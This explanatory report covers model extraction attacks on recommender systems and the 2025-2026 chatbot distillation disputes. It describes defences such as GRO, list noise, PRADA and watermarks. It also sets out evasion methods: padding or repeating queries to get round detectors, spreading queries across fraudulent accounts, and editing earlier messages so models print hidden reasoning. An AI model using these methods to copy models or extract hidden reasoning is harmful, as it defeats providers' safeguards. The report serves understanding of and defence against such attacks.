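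Constant retraining changes the target while the attacker is copying it. On the sites that Yang and colleagues tested, fake visits typically affected the lists after 24 to 48 hours, so a nine-day collection could easily cover several versions of a recommender. Oh and colleagues found that retraining can reorder the lists while barely affecting accuracy. A rival who wants good recommendations can therefore use an older copy, but someone planning to promote an item needs a recent one. Retraining does help attackers who use data poisoning, because the model can't learn from fake users until the owner retrains it.

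A changing catalogue matters more for some businesses than for others. Most films on a streaming service will still be there next month, so a copy of its recommender could stay useful for a while. On eBay, items disappear from the lists once they sell out, and a short-video app receives new videos all the time. The surrogates in the 2021 experiments learned a vector for each item from the target's lists, so they had no basis for ranking items that appeared after the attacker stopped collecting those lists. A surrogate that used titles or images could handle new items better, but the experiments didn't include one.

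None of these studies copied a commercial platform's personalised ranking or reports that anyone else has. *Reverse Attack* comes closest, having copied the similar-item lists on Amazon, Airbnb and NetEase Music. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that had copied a competitor's recommender would have good reason to keep quiet, and collecting data slowly can look like ordinary browsing.

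## Defending a recommender by changing its lists

The prediction services of 2016 could defend their models by rounding the scores they returned, but a ranked list contains no scores. A recommender's owner can change only which items appear, their order and how many there are. Unless the owner can tell attackers from customers, both get the changed lists, so a change that makes the lists less useful to an attacker may also make them less useful to customers.

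### Training a recommender to mislead its copies

Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, proposed what they believe is the first defence designed for this problem. Their method, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), trains the recommender to produce lists that suit customers but teach a copy badly. The training tries to minimise

L_target − L_copy

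L_target is the recommender's ordinary loss, which is low when the recommender ranks the items people actually choose next near the top. L_copy is the loss of a copy that has learned as much as possible from the recommender's lists.

The owner doesn't know what kind of surrogate an attacker will train, so GRO trains a stand-in called the student alongside the target. The student has the same architecture as the target and learns from the target's lists with the 2021 loss. The owner discards the student once training ends.

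To increase the student's loss, the owner has to know how changing the target's list would affect that loss. Training normally gets this information from a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in a number. But a list can't change by a tiny amount, because two films are in either one order or the other. A slight change in their scores usually leaves the list unchanged.

GRO therefore rewrites the list as a swap matrix, a table of ones and zeros with a row for each place and a column for each item. Suppose the catalogue has three items and the target returns A, B:

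| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second place | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The student scores A at 1.0, B at 0.8 and C at 0.1. Multiplying each row by these scores and summing gives 1.0 for first place and 0.8 for second. If both margins in the 2021 loss are 0.5, first place should lead second by at least 0.5 but leads by only 0.2, so the loss is 0.3. The unlisted item, C, adds nothing because it trails both A and B by more than 0.5.

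The entries in the matrix are numbers, so the gradient can measure what would happen to the loss if one of them rose slightly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Second place | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

GRO takes the item with the largest value in each row, which gives the list C, A. If the target returned that list, the student's loss would be 2.9 instead of 0.3 (GRO sums the loss terms instead of averaging them).

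The target can't simply adopt the new list, because customers would get poor recommendations. GRO instead adds a swap loss, which compares the target's own scores, s, for the old and new items in each of the k places:

L_swap = 1/k × Σ max(0, s(old item) − s(new item) + margin)

If the target scores A, B and C at 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and the margin is 0.5, first place adds 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.3. Second place adds 1.5 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0, so the swap loss, their average, is 0.65. Training reduces it by raising C's score relative to A's, while the ordinary loss favours the items people chose. The weight λ controls how much the swap loss counts.

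The gradients are crude because each row is the student's list of scores multiplied by a single number. The largest value in a row always belongs to the student's highest-scoring or lowest-scoring item, so on a list of 100, the new matrix can select the same one or two items in dozens of places. Zhang and Chen note that such repeats can occur, and they expect items from the original list to fill most of the places that a repeated item can't take.

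### How well GRO worked

Zhang and Chen protected BERT4Rec models trained on Steam, MovieLens-1M and MovieLens-20M. They ran the 2021 attack with 3,000 autoregressive histories and lists of 100 items, and measured how well the targets and copies predicted people's next choices from the whole catalogue. For comparison, they tried shuffling each list at random and reversing it.

On both film datasets, GRO kept the target more useful than shuffling or reversing did and produced the worst copies. It also worked when the attacker trained a NARM surrogate, even though the student was a BERT4Rec model. On MovieLens-1M, reversing the lists degraded the copy about as much as GRO did when the attacker had 1,000 histories, but failed to protect the target when the attacker had 5,000. Reversing is hardly practical anyway, because it puts the best recommendation in 100th place, and an attacker who suspected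 it could reverse the lists again.

On Steam, copies made from shuffled or reversed lists were at least as good as the defended target. GRO made the copy much worse, but Zhang and Chen report that it gave customers slightly worse recommendations than the other two defences did. That is hard to explain if they shuffled all 100 games, because each game would then have only a 10% chance of landing in the top ten, and customers should have lost most of their good recommendations.

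The same team gave exact figures for GRO's cost in a later paper. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, measured how often a person's next item was in first place or in the top ten of the whole catalogue:

| Dataset | First place, unprotected | First place, GRO | Top ten, unprotected | Top ten, GRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 3.65% | 2.58% | 20.16% | 18.08% |
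| MovieLens-20M | 2.80% | 2.26% | 14.96% | 13.95% |
| Steam | 12.13% | 11.99% | 19.93% | 19.87% |
| Beauty | 0.42% | 0.45% | 2.96% | 2.85% |

On MovieLens-1M, customers lost about a tenth of the correct top-ten recommendations and nearly three in ten of the correct first-place recommendations. On Steam, they lost almost none of either. The owner also has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. The best values were 0.1 for MovieLens-1M, 1.0 for MovieLens-20M and 0.001 for Steam, with no obvious pattern.

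The GRO experiments measured how well the copies recommend, but not how closely they agree with the target. They therefore show that GRO can hurt a rival who wants a working product, but not whether it would stop a seller from using a copy to plan a promotion.

### Replacing items and shortening lists

A simpler defence needs no special training. For their NARM model on Beauty, Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the items on each list with random products:

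| Attack | Agreement@10, normal lists | Agreement@10, 10% replaced | Copy's Recall@10, normal lists | Copy's Recall@10, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random histories | 0.626 | 0.356 | 0.470 | 0.365 |
| 2021 attack | 0.321 | 0.323 | 0.364 | 0.360 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.397 |

The defence weakened two of the attacks considerably. Replacing one item in ten affects nearly a fifth of the neighbouring pairs on a list, and the 2021 loss trains the copy on every pair. The 2021 attack itself did no worse, perhaps because the random products added items to its histories that the recommender doesn't usually show.

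Zhao and colleagues call the effect on customers slight but don't give a figure. Each good recommendation has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random product, which will almost never be a good substitute. Customers should lose roughly a tenth of their correct recommendations, as they did with GRO on MovieLens-1M.

Zhu and colleagues went further, replacing between 5 and 25 of the 50 items on a list with random picks from the 100 most popular. They chose popular items because people rarely dislike them strongly. Agreement fell as they replaced more items, but so did the target's own Recall.

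Some of that fall in agreement happened because the target was now recommending random items that no copy could predict, not because the copies got worse. Agreement fell even for PTD and PTA, the two attacks that never use the target's lists, so the defence can't have changed how those copies learned. With half the list replaced, a copy of the original ranking could have low agreement with the target and still give customers better recommendations than the target does.

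Shorter lists inconvenience customers less. When Zhao and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 items, longer lists gave the attacker a better recommender that agreed more closely with the target model. Few people look through 100 recommendations, so a shop can return ten without most customers noticing. The attacker can partly make up for this with more queries, but a short list never shows how the model orders the items further down.

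### Detecting unusual queries

An owner who could recognise attackers could send bad lists only to them. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for image classifiers that measures the distance between each new image from a client and that client's nearest earlier image with the same label. Ordinary customers' distances roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker who makes new images by altering old ones in fixed steps produces spikes. On handwritten digits, the detector caught two such attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms from the simulated customers. Other attacks get past it. In *ES Attack* (2020), none of 300,000 artificial images triggered the detector. Mei, Zhang and colleagues found in *D-ADD* (2025) that the detector could barely distinguish the ordinary photographs used in a Knockoff Nets attack from a customer's queries.

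Click histories are harder to judge than images because, as Zhang and Chen point out, real people behave so irregularly that it is difficult to define an abnormal sequence of clicks. Someone who shops for a wedding, a toddler and a new boiler in one afternoon could look more suspicious than an attacker who clicks on recommendations. A false alarm would give that person bad recommendations. PRADA also needs at least 100 queries from a client before it can detect an attack, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over many accounts. The owner would then have to look for links between accounts, as chatbot companies do.

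Language models may make detection harder. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) tested fake users controlled by a language model against two detectors and found them substantially harder to spot. Its fake users were meant to promote items rather than copy a model, but LLM4MEA also uses a language model to imitate customers.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's behaviour that the model's owner can look for in a suspected copy. It can prove copying but doesn't prevent it. It helps only if the owner can query the copy, which is possible when a rival offers the copy to the public but not when a seller uses it privately.

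Zhang, Long and colleagues designed a watermark, AOW, which is a sequence of items that no customer would choose. They start with one item, pick the next from the 100 that the recommender ranks lowest, and repeat. They then train the recommender to reproduce the sequence. To test a suspected copy, the owner submits the first few items and checks whether the next one is near the top of the list. On MovieLens-1M, the watermark lowered top-ten accuracy slightly, from 20.16% to 19.69%.

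A five-item watermark survived the 2021 attack well, with the copies putting the expected item in their top ten every time on three datasets and 75% of the time on Beauty. A 20-item watermark would be stronger evidence, because another model is less likely to reproduce it by chance, but it survived only 11% of the time on MovieLens-1M and never on Beauty. Strange sequences are also easy to notice. In *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, a simple detector based on item popularity and on which items follow each other found all of them. Someone running a stolen copy could therefore recognise the owner's test and change the answer.

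That paper's own watermark, GREW, has no special sequence. A secret key marks about a third of the catalogue as green, with a different selection for each history, and the recommender slightly favours green items that were already close to the top of the list. No single list looks odd, but the owner can count green items over thousands of lists. Their share was between 30% and 34% in ordinary models and between 45% and 59% in watermarked ones. The researchers measure the excess with

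Z = (observed share − expected share) / √(expected share × (1 − expected share) / N)

where N is the number of recommendations counted. They treat a score above 4 as proof of ownership. Copies made with the 2021 attack scored 5.1 for BERT4Rec and 6.5 for SASRec.

Those two scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The formula expects 33% of an ordinary model's recommendations to be green, but the SASRec model without a watermark had 33.9%. With about 120,800 recommendations, that gives a score of 6.9, so the test would have wrongly identified this model as a copy. The published scores for the watermarked models match those obtained by comparing each model with itself before watermarking, but an owner doesn't have that baseline for a rival's model. The formula also treats recommendations as independent, although GREW gives similar items the same colour and a customer's list usually contains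 similar items.

GREW also made the copies less faithful. On MovieLens-1M, Agreement@10 fell from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec and from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec. But the BERT4Rec copy's Recall@10 rose from 0.754 to 0.771, so a rival who wanted a working recommender would have lost nothing. Among the original models that serve customers, NARM's top-ten accuracy on MovieLens-1M fell from 27.56% to 26.29%, while accuracy for the other two hardly changed.

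*Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) covers a different kind of theft, in which someone trains a model on data without permission. The owner marks the data so that they can tell when this has happened.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The PRADA paper tested an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked and sent extra images to make the distances look normal. Hiding 1,600 real queries would take 14,274 extra ones, and across the attacks tested, the extra queries numbered three to ten times the real ones. These are minimum figures, because they come from calculating which distances the attacker would need, without making the images. The detector therefore made copying take more queries but didn't rule it out.

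The defences for recommenders have been through easier tests. GRO and GREW were tested only against the 2021 attack, whose loss GRO's student also uses. Random replacement was tested against a newer attack, LLM4MEA, but that attack included no step to remove the random items. Zhang, Long and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker who wants to defeat the defence, by training watermarked models further on new data. A five-item watermark was still detectable when the new data amounted to 10% of the original, but it had mostly disappeared at 20%, when the model had also lost much of its accuracy.

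None of these experiments let the attacker repeat a query and combine the answers, though doing so should work well against random replacement. Suppose the attacker submits the same history three times and keeps the items that appear at least twice. If the recommender picks new random items each time, a genuine item has a 97% chance of being kept, while a random product from the Beauty catalogue has almost none. The attack would need three times as many queries but would remove nearly all the noise. The owner could prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same history. The attacker could then change one early click between queries, since the list depends mostly on the latest clicks.

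Repeating queries wouldn't help against GRO, because its lists aren't random. But GRO trains the target against one kind of student and one loss. An attacker who used Sim4Rec's loss, or a rival with its own customer data, might be harder to mislead. GRO also gives attackers the same lists as customers, so a copy that reproduced those lists exactly would recommend as well as the protected model.

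## Copying chatbots on a large scale: the disputes of 2025 and 2026

Chatbot companies have published far more about being copied than recommender companies have. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials have accused Chinese AI companies of training models on the answers of American models. The largest campaign they describe involved 151 million exchanges, about 150 times the number of lists in the biggest 2021 recommender experiment. Training on a model's answers copies it only partially, even at that scale.

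### What a model learns from another model's answers

In distillation, engineers call the model being copied the teacher and the surrogate the student. A chatbot's answer is a series of tokens, and the student learns to predict each one from the text before it. If the student assigns a probability of 0.2 to the teacher's next token, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. After training on many answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

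This doesn't recover the teacher's weights. The student keeps its own architecture and usually starts from its own earlier training. Text reveals much less than the token scores that researchers used in 2024 to recover one layer of OpenAI's models. The student learns mostly what the attacker asks about, so a million answers about programming won't teach it much law. But a rival doesn't need fidelity, because a student that fixes a bug differently is just as useful.

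When the student trains by reinforcement learning, a strong model can also act as teacher by scoring the student's attempts or inventing the tasks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker gets and how much computing power is available to train it.

A student model can learn more from an answer that includes the reasoning than from the answer alone. Suppose someone asks how many boxes of 12 pens a school needs to give 150 pupils one each, and the teacher model answers 13. A student that sees only the 13 could learn to divide and round up, or to divide, drop the fraction and add one. Both rules give 13 here, but for 144 pupils the second rule gives 13 when the right answer is 12. If the answer includes "150 / 12 = 12.5, so round up", the student can learn the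 right rule from one example. A long programming task has many more steps where the answer alone doesn't show which method to use.

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic normally show users only a summary of it. Both companies have tested how much the full reasoning helps someone copy a model. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

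OpenAI's experiment, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), started two students from the same model. The teacher, a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, did programming and defensive security work. One student trained on summaries of its reasoning and the other on the full text, and both then had a little reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests when they could reason at greatest length, up to about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

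| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The advantage disappeared when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the other scored 13.6%. Perhaps the second student had picked up the teacher's habit of reasoning at length and ran out of tokens. These experiments measure only what the hidden reasoning adds to a summary. Measuring a student's total gain from the teacher would require a third student that had seen none of the teacher's work.

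### The accusations

The dispute became public in January 2025, around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In a memo to US lawmakers on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of disguising how it got access, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

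Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for three companies. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
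| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. The grading tasks would have let DeepSeek use Claude as the scorer in reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspects that the political questions were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

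The operators avoided attention by using resellers and spreading their requests over many accounts. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could be one programmer's ordinary use.

The number of reported exchanges and the government's involvement both grew during 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a White House memorandum of April 23 that described deliberate, industrial-scale activity by foreign entities based mainly in China. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, gives the report's total as almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Of these, 151 million took place between May and July and were attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group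 that makes the Qwen models. This was about nine times the total for the three February campaigns.

Three US security agencies made the broadest accusation, also in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accuse Moonshot, for example, of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data the company got by distillation.

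The advisory says DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and many months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have described several campaigns as one. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out early enough to have helped train the version of R1 that started the dispute.

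On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning in readable form, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it stopped the campaign. Some of the prompts may have failed.

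That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, far too few for a detector like PRADA, which checks each client separately. OpenAI had to find the pattern across accounts.

### What the companies counted and what they inferred

The exchange counts come from the providers' own records and are the most reliable part of the evidence, but they still involve some judgement. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so someone had to decide which requests belonged to the campaign.

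Deciding who was behind the requests takes more inference. Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other data from the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence, though it sounds strong. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this. The company told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

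Knowing who owned an account also doesn't show what it was used for. The agencies write that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. An engineer using it that way would break Anthropic's rules on access from China without necessarily distilling anything. Ordinary work is a less likely explanation for the other pattern Anthropic describes, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

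Intent is also hard to judge because distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method. Some researchers use other companies' models openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a version of Qwen.

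Chinese officials gave the same defence in July 2026, when the US Commerce Department raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu. According to a US official, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Alibaba didn't answer Reuters' questions about published work in which its researchers used OpenAI's models.

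### How much the rivals gained

How much distillation helped the Chinese companies is the least certain part of these disputes. The three US agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' model development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of queries only shows how much effort a company made, and it may have discarded most of the answers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

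Some American researchers have doubts too. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's February accusations, treats the size of the performance benefit as the central question. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains why that question is hard to answer. A developer might use a GPT model to write a first batch of examples, train a small specialised model on them, and use that model to process data for the main one. After several such stages, it is hard to tell how much of the final model's ability came from GPT.

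OpenAI's experiment with the two students partly supports both sides. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on full reasoning began 11.8 points ahead. Reinforcement learning then added 25.1 points to its score and 29.1 to the other student's, which narrowed the gap. Both gains were larger than the initial lead, so reinforcement learning mattered more than access to the hidden reasoning. On ExploitBench, however, the lead grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. A developer with good training methods can therefore make up for some of the missing reasoning, but a student trained on the full reasoning may also gain more from later training.

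The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much or how little they helped the student model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but 30 times as many as the o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers chose. A few thousand well-chosen solutions to hard problems might teach a student more than millions of routine ones. Measuring the benefit would require training the same student on no answers, 10,000, 100,000 and a million, and comparing the results. The companies compared full reasoning with summaries, which doesn't measure how much a student gains from a given number of answers.

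According to the Reuters investigation, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough. Still, a company can gain a lot without catching up completely. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

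### How the providers responded

In February, Anthropic took its first measures: it used classifiers to look for copying patterns in the traffic, shared warning signs with other companies and cloud providers, and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which attackers had often exploited. It then focused on the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, estimates from early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90% to 99%.

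During a long conversation, Anthropic's interface gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue its work. Editing the earlier messages had become a common way to make the model print that reasoning. One of the main changes, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, is that the interface now checks that those messages, the instructions and the list of tools are unchanged. If they aren't, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the reasoning. The rule started with accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, and covers every account on the two newest models.

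Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and it lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

OpenAI made similar changes, which it set out on November 20 in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and classifiers check both the requests and the responses. They also check the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, often in linked groups. In its own tests, attacks by six AI models succeeded as follows:

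| Reasoning sought | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The attacking models could adapt their approach to what they observed, so this was a harder test than most defences for recommenders have faced. But they had only the information available to an outside user, which didn't include how the defences worked. Because the model and the defences changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

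Anthropic's estimate comes from real traffic, but a company can count only the extraction it detects. If a campaign moved to another company's models, that would also look like a success. A 90% reduction would still leave many exchanges if the attacker were large enough. One-tenth of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would be about 15 million, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns combined.

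### The cost to customers and to the providers

Some legitimate software routinely edits old messages, usually to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools. Developers now have to rewrite that software or let the model lose its earlier reasoning. The model may then have to repeat that reasoning, which takes longer and costs more, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the answers can also get worse. Both companies offer a built-in way to shorten conversations that avoids the problem.

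Anthropic says its classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, the classifier could mistakenly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and the company has charged for blocked requests since September 24. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November document gives no false alarm rate, so OpenAI's customers can't make the same calculation.

In the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, developer O'Shei (2026) objects to hiding the reasoning at all. O'Shei argues that customers pay for those tokens, and that an unsupervised AI agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that something is going wrong, though O'Shei grants that the reasoning isn't always reliable. Summaries and records of the agent's actions still give customers some warning, but a summary can leave out the step that would have alarmed them. The objection is hard to answer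 because the detail that helps customers check an agent also helps others copy the model.

The three US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. As with sending bad recommendations to suspicious visitors, a false alarm would hurt an honest customer. That customer wouldn't know the answers had been altered, whereas a blocked request produces an error they can report.

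The defences also cost Anthropic money, because copiers are paying customers. According to 许, the company gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic, and it admits that doing nothing would have been easier. Anthropic wants other developers and resellers to adopt similar defences, because copiers it turns away can otherwise switch to the least protected strong model.

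## What the owner of a copied model loses

After someone copies a model, the owner still has the original, its users and any query fees the attacker paid, so any loss depends on what the attacker does with the copy. It can take four forms:

- **Development cost.** The rival gets for a small sum what the owner spent years building. The owner doesn't have to pay that money again, but does have to recover it through prices, whereas the rival can charge less.
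- **Sales and licences.** Customers may move to the rival, and a company that would have paid for a licence no longer needs one.
- **Query fees.** A customer who has copied a model can make every later prediction without paying the owner.
- **Attacks planned on the copy.** A seller who works out how to push a product up a shop's lists leaves the shop with worse recommendations.

The attacker's gain can be much larger or smaller than the owner's loss. Suppose a recommender would cost a rival $5 million to develop and $100,000 to copy. The rival saves $4.9 million by copying it. If the rival operates in a country the owner doesn't serve, the owner may lose only the chance to sell a licence there. If the rival instead puts the copy online for anyone to download, the rival may earn nothing while the owner loses customers to everyone who uses the copy.

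*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, raises a longer-term concern that copying weakens the commercial incentive to invest in leading models. That would harm customers as well as owners, but the effect depends on how much income owners lose to copying.

### When copying pays

An attacker who cares only about money will copy a model if

V(F) > Q × c + T + p × L

V(F) is how much more a copy with fidelity F is worth to the attacker than the best model they could get without copying. Q is the number of queries and c is the cost of each. T is the cost of building and training the copy, p is the chance of losing a lawsuit, and L is what losing would cost.

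Here is the calculation for a copy made from a million lists, about the number in the 2021 MovieLens experiment. All the prices are invented:

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the lists | 1,000,000 at $0.002 each, for accounts and automation | $2,000 |
| Training | Rented computers | $500 |
| Staff | One engineer for about six weeks | $20,000 |
| Expected legal cost | 2% chance of losing $1 million | $20,000 |
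| Total | | $42,500 |

Suppose the copy shares about seven and a half of the target's top ten films and would add $50,000 to a rival film service's profit over a year. Copying the model would cost $42,500, so the rival would gain $7,500. A seller who hopes to earn $10,000 by promoting one product would have no financial reason to copy it, because the cost would exceed the earnings.

At these prices, the lists are a minor expense. So is inventing the histories, since the language model in one LLM4MEA attack cost only $7.69. If the platform made each list ten times as expensive to collect, the total would rise to $60,500 and the rival would give up. Doubling the chance of losing a lawsuit would have about the same effect. A defence therefore only has to make copying unprofitable. Defences that spoil the lists lower V instead.

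How V changes with fidelity depends on the attacker's aim. V may hardly rise for a rival with its own service once the copy is accurate. For someone planning an attack, V stays close to zero until fidelity is high.

The calculation also assumes that the copy stays useful for a year. If the rival had to collect a million new lists and retrain every month, 11 more rounds at $2,500 each would bring the total to $70,000, and copying would lose money.

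### What Netflix's recommender is worth

The best-known estimate of a recommender's value comes from Netflix itself. *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), by two of its executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, estimated that personalisation and recommendations together were worth more than $1 billion a year to the company, mainly because fewer members cancelled. That was about a seventh of Netflix's 2015 revenue.

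If someone copied Netflix's recommender, Netflix would still have the original, and members would still find films they liked. It would lose only the members who left because a rival's recommendations had improved, and many members would stay for programmes that the rival doesn't have. Its loss would therefore be less than $1 billion a year.

The Netflix Prize suggests that the algorithm itself was worth much less than the whole system. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict members' ratings with 10% less error than its own software. A team won in 2009. The rules required the winners to give Netflix a non-exclusive license to their method and to publish it, so competitors could use it too. Netflix later said it had adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest but not the final winning combination, because the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering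 work. By then it was also moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, where it could observe what people watched instead of relying on ratings.

A company that publishes its best prediction method presumably expects to keep its advantage through things like its data, its catalogue and the software around the model. A copy made from the model's ranked lists doesn't include the data, but it captures some of what the model learned from it, which the published method doesn't contain.

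Live tests give smaller figures for the value of a better model. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Russian company Yandex added to its system for choosing advertisements. In a randomised test on live traffic, the model raised revenue by 2.26% for search advertisements and by 0.43% across Yandex's network of partner sites. These figures measure the gain from one improvement to a working system, which is closer to what a rival with a decent recommender would gain from a copy. They don't show what Yandex would lose if a competitor gained the same improvement.

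### What TikTok's algorithm is worth

Governments and investors have also had to decide how to treat a recommender as property. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer its algorithm abroad.

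The US Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of it. According to the Oman Observer's *What is so special about TikTok's algorithm?*, ByteDance maintained until a few months before the eventual deal that it would rather close the American app than sell it. The company may have valued its exclusive hold on the algorithm more than its American business. But the export rule limited what it could sell, so its refusal isn't a reliable measure of how much it valued that hold.

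The deal closed in January 2026. Silver Lake, one of the investors, gives the main terms in its press release announcing TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the new company, and Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX hold 15% each. The joint venture is to retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. TikTok's existing US businesses, which are outside the venture, continue to manage e-commerce, advertising and marketing. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement looked much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

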